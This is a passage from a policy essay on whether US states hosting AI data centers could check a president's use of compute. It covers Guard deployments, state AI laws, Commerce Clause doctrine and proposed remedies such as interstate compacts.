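States have also refused to hand over data the executive wanted. The Justice Department sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for voter rolls that included private details, and courts threw out most of the cases, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). But Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, which host the three largest data centers, were among the states that gave the department their lists.

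### Governors and the National Guard since 2025

The president's recent use of the National Guard is a more direct test of whether governors would refuse, because he asked them for their own soldiers or took control of those soldiers himself.

| Deployment | What governors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | California's Democratic governor objected and sued | An appeals court let the president keep control of the troops |
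| Washington, D.C., from August 2025 | Several Republican governors sent troops, including those of Ohio, Tennessee and Georgia; Vermont's declined | The deployment continued into 2026 |
| Portland, September 2025 | Oregon's Democratic governor objected, and the state sued | A judge blocked it within a week |
| Memphis, October 2025 | Tennessee's Republican governor agreed | A state judge ruled against it but let it continue during an appeal |
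| Chicago, October 2025 | Illinois's Democratic governor objected and the state sued; Texas's Republican governor offered 400 troops | A judge blocked it three days after the state sued |
| New Orleans, December 2025 | Louisiana's Republican governor asked for troops | About 350 stayed through Mardi Gras in February 2026 |

The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Illinois*. The administration relied on a law that lets the president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. On December 23, 2025, the justices voted 6 to 3 against letting the deployment go ahead. They read "regular forces" as probably meaning the military. On that reading, the president could use this law only where the military could lawfully enforce federal law, and the administration hadn't shown that the military could do so in Illinois. Eight days later, Trump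 announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

Illinois won because the president had probably exceeded the power Congress gave him, not because its governor had a right to refuse. The ruling was provisional and did not decide whether he could use the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send in troops to suppress rebellion or enforce federal law. If Congress had clearly authorized a president to use AI for surveillance, a state would find it much harder to stop him this way.

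Nearly every governor followed party lines. The main exception, Vermont's Phil Scott, is a Republican in a strongly Democratic state. Abbott's offer also shows how easily one state can make up for another's refusal. When Illinois wouldn't cooperate, the president turned to soldiers from Texas, and only a court order covering both states' soldiers stopped the deployment. He could similarly move a computing job to a friendlier state.

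States have been less successful when the president used only federal employees. In January 2026, Minnesota asked a federal judge to halt an operation that had sent about 3,000 immigration agents to the Minneapolis area, and the judge refused. A surveillance program run by federal staff on rented chips would resemble that operation more than the Guard deployments, because the president wouldn't need anything from the state government.

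Members of the president's party sometimes resist him. In December 2025, the Indiana Senate voted 31 to 19 to reject a congressional map that Trump wanted. Twenty-one Republicans voted against it, even though Trump had threatened to support challengers to Republicans who opposed him. Indiana hosts the New Carlisle data center, so this is some evidence that a Republican-led host state might refuse an extreme demand. But the map was public and senators had weeks to hear from voters, while a governor faced with a secret program might have to decide alone in a day.

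### When the state is the danger

The argument for giving states a check on the president assumes that they would use it to protect people's rights, but for much of American history many states violated those rights. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for generations, and it took federal courts, laws and sometimes troops to stop them. If a future Justice Department used AI to search millions of police records for evidence of racial discrimination, a governor who wanted to protect the police could call the search an abuse of federal power and try to shut it down.

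States also differ in how democratic they are today. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Jacob Grumbach scored them from 2000 to 2018 on 51 indicators, such as how easily people can register to vote and how far district maps favor one party. Grumbach then compared states whose legislatures and governorships changed hands with states where control stayed the same. Republican control substantially lowered a state's score, while party competition and polarization made little difference. Scores fell especially far in North Carolina and Wisconsin.

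Skeptics object that the index measures rules more than their effects. A study by the economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons (2021) found that strict voter-identification laws had no significant effect on overall turnout. Republicans also took over many state governments in 2010, just before every state had to redraw its districts, so some of the decline may reflect which party drew the maps. Democrats draw slanted maps too. After Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts in 2025 to gain seats, California's voters approved a map designed to gain seats for Democrats.

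These objections weaken the claim that one party is to blame more than the case for caution about states. Slanted district maps can let a party control a legislature after losing the statewide vote, which is a good reason not to give the legislature alone the power to refuse. Governors and most attorneys general are elected statewide, so district maps can't keep them in office, though restrictive voting rules still might.

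Even a fairly elected governor could misuse the power. Anthropic's rent at the two Colossus sites is about $41 million a day, so a governor who could switch off both could do a lot of damage to a single tenant in a week. The governor could also use the threat to demand a highway grant, a favorable map or the end of a federal investigation. A public fight with the current president would become more tempting as the governor got closer to running for president.

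Bargaining would also make the check less useful against real abuses. Suppose a governor discovers an unlawful surveillance program, threatens to cut the power, and withdraws the threat when the president releases $500 million in disaster aid. The state's residents get the money, and the program continues. A president with a large federal budget could afford many such deals.

Legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in the Washington Examiner article *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (2026) that courts must not let states opt out of building data centers, because AI is a national project. He compares construction bans with an Iowa law against long trucks and an Arizona law against long trains, which the Supreme Court struck down because they burdened interstate commerce. That comparison works better against a state that keeps data centers out than against one that hosts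 them and objects to a particular use. Iowa could have defended a ban on trucking stolen goods much more easily than its ban on long trucks, even though the stolen-goods ban would also have slowed some trucks.

A state could make its refusals harder to abuse by passing a law that let the governor suspend one customer's use of a site for ten days, required written reasons, and ended the suspension unless a state judge found evidence of a crime. The judge could read any secret evidence in private. This review would make it harder for a governor to sell the state's consent, because the judge would see the evidence even if the governor later wanted to drop the matter. The law wouldn't help much in a state where the governor, the attorney general and the judges all supported the president, since nobody would start the process.

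## The cost of fifty sets of rules

Host states could use their powers wisely against a president and still do harm if AI companies had to satisfy fifty incompatible sets of rules. Critics of state AI laws call this fragmentation, but they use the word for three different problems. A reporting law like California's causes one of them, and a governor's power to switch off a data center causes another.

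### Duplicate duties, contradictory duties and blocking

Duplicate duties make a company do much the same work several times. A developer that loses control of a model might have to report it to California, New York and Illinois on three different forms. That takes staff time, but the company can meet every deadline by working to the shortest one.

When state laws contradict each other, a company cannot treat all its customers alike. Suppose one state required chatbot companies to keep all conversations for two years and another required them to delete conversations after 30 days. A company could obey both laws only by sorting its users by state. If the states instead had contradictory rules about how to train the model, the company might have to train two models.

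Blocking happens when one state forbids what others allow. Minnesota became the first state to ban AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued days before the ban took effect on August 1, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The Justice Department backed xAI, warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the industry, but did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. In September, the judge again refused to block the ban and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

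The frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly duplicate paperwork. They require documents and reports, and none of them forbids a model that another state permits. A host state's key would cause almost no duplication, but using it could block services that other states allow. Minnesota's ban affects people in Minnesota, but if Indiana shut down the New Carlisle data center, customers who depend on its chips could lose service in every state.

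Tennessee may already have a law that works this way. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a startup lobby that opposes the law, describes a new statute that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. Courts can order a company to shut down or retrain a model that breaks the law. If Engine has described it correctly, a court in the state that hosts Colossus 2 could take a chatbot away from users nationwide.

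### How many laws there are

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 AI bills introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, and 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted in 2025. In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data-center laws by July 1. The number of AI laws was slightly lower than by the same date in 2025, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29.

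The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. The Institute for Family Studies reached 276 enacted bills by including state budgets that pay for AI research. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, the policy analyst Dean Ball accepts the often-quoted figure of 1,000 state AI bills for 2025 but considers the vast majority unimportant.

Very few of these laws regulate frontier developers. Brennen found that only two states acted on frontier AI in the first half of 2026. Illinois's legislature passed a safety law with yearly outside audits, and Connecticut enacted whistleblower protections but nothing else from the California model. States passed 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the same period. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reported that nearly 100 chatbot bills were creating an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape".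 Only some require age checks, and Oregon's law lets individuals sue.

The frontier laws, by contrast, are very similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose the same main duties, including publishing a safety framework and assessing each model's risks. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a company that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet both. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed Illinois's bill as "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

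That agreement could end whenever one state goes further. California's proposed limits on the compute developers use to build more capable models have no counterpart in New York or Illinois.

### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have measured what the frontier laws cost a developer. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned on December 1 that inconsistent definitions and duties can raise compliance costs, but its announcement gave no figure. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI start-ups and wants courts to limit state AI laws, but in its paper *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) concede that judges rarely see systematic data on either the costs or the benefits of such laws. They propose that legislatures publish an estimate with every AI bill and that companies report their actual costs anonymously.

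The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* concluded in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. That is little evidence about the frontier laws, because California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect. The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws is a 2022 figure for privacy from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies. It estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. But privacy laws cover almost any business that keeps customer records, while the frontier laws cover a handful of companies.

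Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a large developer needs 20 people, at $400,000 a year each, to comply with the first state's law. That would cost $8 million a year, which is what Anthropic pays SpaceX for less than five hours of computing. If the other 49 states each passed their own version and each version took two more people, the total would rise to about $47 million a year, or 28 hours of computing. That is a small amount for Anthropic, but it would be more than 9% of revenue for a developer that had just passed California's $500 million revenue threshold.

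The frontier laws are cheap for the companies they mainly target. They would become a real burden only if many states wrote their own versions and applied them to much smaller developers. None of this helps estimate the cost of a key, which would be the value of the work a state wrongly stopped.

### The case for one national rule

Engine argues that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. That is a fair description of the chatbot laws, but it fits the frontier laws less well because their main duties apply only to large developers. Engine answers that rules for the biggest models still affect the start-ups that build on them. Alvarez accepts that small companies' worries may have some basis but thinks large companies would gain at least as much from preemption, because they would face less scrutiny.

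The second argument, made in a Lawfare article, is that a patchwork of "conflicting and costly" state and local rules will undermine the country's ability to compete with China unless Congress preempts them. Reporting laws are weak evidence for this, since they use up lawyers' time rather than chips. Blocking is much stronger evidence, because a state that wrongly closed a gigawatt site for a month would take away computing power that American companies couldn't quickly replace.

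Kevin Frazier objects on democratic grounds in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, arguing that a state's authority ends at its border and that no state may rule another state's residents because it has more people or money. At the founding, Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population but no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs. Frazier writes that a pork producer can build new pens for the California market, but training a second frontier model for California would cost a billion dollars, so everyone would get the model that California wanted. Frazier would leave the development of frontier models to Congress and let states regulate how people use them.

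This objection mostly doesn't apply to SB 53, because a company can comply by publishing documents, without changing its model. It does apply to California's proposed compute limits, which could delay new models for the whole country. It applies even more strongly to a host state's key, because the president is elected nationally and a governor who stopped a federal program would be overruling voters in 49 other states. If the program was an illegal attempt to spy on those voters, most of them might be grateful, but they would have had no say in the decision.

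This is awkward for anyone who wants states to check a president. A refusal that affected only the state's own residents would satisfy Frazier but would hardly inconvenience the president. The more a refusal accomplishes, the more it affects people elsewhere. The best answer is that a host state would be controlling only what happens on its own land, and the president could still take the work to another state. That answer weakens as compute becomes concentrated in fewer places.

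### The dormant Commerce Clause

Frazier's argument can also be made in legal terms. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on state laws even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law can violate it by discriminating against other states' businesses, by burdening interstate commerce far more than the law's local benefits justify, or in some cases by controlling business entirely outside the state. Courts call the test for excessive burdens *Pike* balancing, after a 1970 case.

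The leading recent decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains how the justices divided. All nine rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls commerce elsewhere. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. California still won because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, didn't think a court could weigh the burden against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

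The justices didn't say what should happen when two states' requirements conflict. If a second state required the small pens that California forbids, courts might judge the laws by a different standard.

Opponents of state AI laws think AI differs from the pork at issue in *Ross*. The R Street Institute stresses that pork producers had many ways to adapt, such as keeping a separate supply for California. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* replies that AI companies can adapt too. Courts once struck down state internet laws because websites couldn't tell where their visitors were, but companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that a state internet law's validity should depend partly on whether companies can do this.

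Both sides are right about different laws. A company can turn off an image tool for users in Minnesota, but it can't cheaply train a model for one state. Applied to AI, the doctrine might work out roughly like this:

| State rule | Can a company comply in one state only? | Risk under the dormant Commerce Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | It doesn't need to, since the model stays the same | Low |
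| Ban a feature for users in the state | Yes, if it can locate them | Low |
| Change how companies train models everywhere | No | High |
| Ban a use of chips inside the state | Yes, by moving that work | Moderate |
| Reserve the state's chips for its own residents | Yes, but the rule discriminates | Very high |

A host state is in a better position here than a home state because it regulates machines inside its own borders. If California tried to limit what a San Francisco company did with chips in Memphis, the company would argue that the training took place entirely in Tennessee. A legal memo for the American Innovators Network (2025), a start-up lobby, shows that this argument still has some force after *Ross*. In 2025, the federal appeals court for Minnesota struck down that state's limits on drug prices because they applied to sales made outside the state.

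A host state that tried to keep compute for itself would face legal trouble. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from reserving cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents. An outright veto might also lead courts to revive an older line of cases. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes treating laws that block interstate commerce more strictly than laws that merely burden it, and relies on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against Washington state, which had refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough service. A state that banned an unlawful kind of surveillance by any customer would have a much better reason than Washington had for protecting an existing bus company.

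No court has yet settled how the Commerce Clause applies to a major AI law. According to Barnes & Thornburg, xAI's suit against Colorado included a Commerce Clause claim objecting that the law reached any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident. The judge paused the case in April and had still not ruled in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Colorado has agreed not to enforce the law or its replacement against xAI. Vanderbilt Law School notes that none of the main state AI laws discriminates against other states' companies, so challengers have to show an undue burden, and they have little data to do so.

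### What defenders of state laws answer

CSIS calls the states test beds. The most demanding proposals, such as the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed 2024 bill, have mostly failed, while milder ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. Congress can now see which provisions companies accept and which they oppose.

Defenders also point to Congress's record. Alvarez notes that the United States still has no comprehensive privacy law after years of debate, partly because technology companies, which complain about the patchwork of state laws, opposed bills that would have replaced it. Alvarez expects Congress to act if state AI laws truly conflict, as it did in the 1990s, when courts disagreed about who was liable for what people posted online.

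*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that Congress's inaction doesn't entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. This is true of laws that violate the dormant Commerce Clause. But states don't need Congress's permission to legislate for their own residents' safety, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* left them a lot of room to do so.

*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* gives examples of national rules Congress made for earlier technologies, including telecommunications, internet taxes and aviation. The Institute for Law & AI draws a different lesson from aviation. In 1978, decades after air travel became common, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, but left in place state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else. Anyone dividing authority over airplanes a few years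 after their invention could not have known that airport noise would matter.

*A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review), by David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes dividing responsibility for AI between the federal government and the states. The federal government would lead on national security, cybersecurity and weapons, and would set binding safety standards. State laws like SB 53 would apply until Congress passed something similar. States would keep control over how data centers operate, because their utility commissions and environmental agencies have decades of experience with electricity and water.

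Beier's division would end most duplicate reporting and let host states keep their physical powers. But those states would have little information, because developers would send their safety reports to federal officials. Congress could fix that with little added burden by requiring developers to send a copy of each federal report to the attorneys general of the states that host their compute.

### Where the compute would go

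Differences among states' rules also threaten the states' ability to check national control. A developer that dislikes one state's rules can build its next data center in another state, on federal land or abroad. The strict state can then lose influence even if its existing data centers stay.

In the earlier example, four states host 4, 3, 2 and 1 gigawatts. An operation that needs 7 gigawatts can't run without the largest state, because the other three have only 6. Suppose the largest state passes a strict law on how companies use chips, developers put all new capacity in the other three, and the total doubles to 20 gigawatts in a year. The strict state still has 4 gigawatts, but the others now have 16. An operation that needs 14 gigawatts, the same 70% of the total, can now run without the strict state.

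A year is realistic, given how quickly Colossus 2 went up. Building abroad is harder, because federal export controls limit where advanced chips can go and a president might not want to put a secret domestic program in a foreign country. But compute that moved abroad would be outside every state's jurisdiction.

How many developers would leave depends on what the law does. Suppose the risk of a shutdown raised the cost of financing a $36 billion site by half a percentage point, or $180 million a year. Anthropic pays that much in rent for the Colossus sites in less than five days. A developer might reasonably accept the risk in a state that could connect its site a few months sooner. A vague law that let a governor stop anything would raise financing costs far more than one that banned a single kind of surveillance.

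Lenient states may also become harder to find. Brennen reports that in 2026, for the first time, both Republican-led and Democratic-led states restricted data centers or increased their oversight. Alabama's utility commission now reviews contracts with very large customers, and Idaho limits where data centers can buy cooling water. But these laws address utility bills and water, so a state could be strict about both without checking how the chips are used. Some states are moving the other way, with "right to compute" laws that treat access to computing as a protected activity. These laws could make it harder for a host state to refuse a use of its chips, depending on their wording.

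### Four ways to reduce fragmentation

| Remedy | Effect on duplicate and contradictory duties | Effect on the states' check |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | Ends both in the areas it covers | Leaves only the powers it doesn't cover |
| Federal floor | Leaves most of both | Leaves it intact |
| Reciprocal recognition | Ends most of both | Leaves it intact if limited to paperwork |
| Interstate compact | Ends both among members | Strengthens it if the largest hosts join |

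A federal ceiling on state rules, like the one in the June 2026 House draft, helps companies most. A ceiling that covered only safety reports would remove most of the duplicate paperwork and leave host states their power over land and electricity. Extending it to data centers would also remove the states' check on national control of compute.

Alvarez prefers a floor and cites the Clean Air Act, under which California could set stricter vehicle standards than the federal ones. Other states could copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers faced two sets of rules instead of fifty. Congress could do the same for AI by letting each state choose between the federal safety rules and one stricter set. But California needed federal waivers for its standards, and Congress and President Trump revoked several in 2025, so a floor meant to check a president shouldn't require federal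 permission.

Under reciprocal recognition, each state would accept a developer's compliance with another state's law. California's SB 53 takes a step in this direction by letting state officials accept equivalent federal incident reports. Congress could force states to recognize one another's rules. The Congressional Research Service describes a farm bill, proposed after *Ross*, that would stop states from holding out-of-state producers to stricter rules than the federal government or the state of production does. A similar law for AI would give every developer a reason to train its models in the most lenient state. Recognition is much safer for reports and audits than for limits on what a model may do.

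An interstate compact is a contract among states, and the only one of the four remedies that could make the check stronger. Suppose the states with 4, 3 and 2 gigawatts agree to decide by majority vote whether to allow a use of their chips. If they vote to refuse, the president has only 1 gigawatt, which isn't enough for an operation that needs 3. If each state independently refuses an abuse with probability 0.5, the compact raises the share of abuses stopped from 19% to 50%. If each wrongly refuses a legitimate use with probability 0.1, it also raises the share of legitimate uses blocked from 0.19% to 2.8%. Members would have less reason to fear losing data centers to one another, though they could still lose them to states outside the compact and to federal land.

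States have shared this kind of power before. Under a 1961 compact, the governors of Delaware, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania and a federal representative each have one vote on projects affecting the Delaware River. In 2021, the four states voted to ban fracking in the river's basin, and the federal representative abstained.

The Constitution would require Congress to consent to a compact among host states, because the compact would increase their power at the federal government's expense. Congress normally consents through a bill or resolution that the president can veto. The states could more easily start by passing identical laws, which need no federal approval, but any state could repeal its law as soon as a developer threatened to leave.
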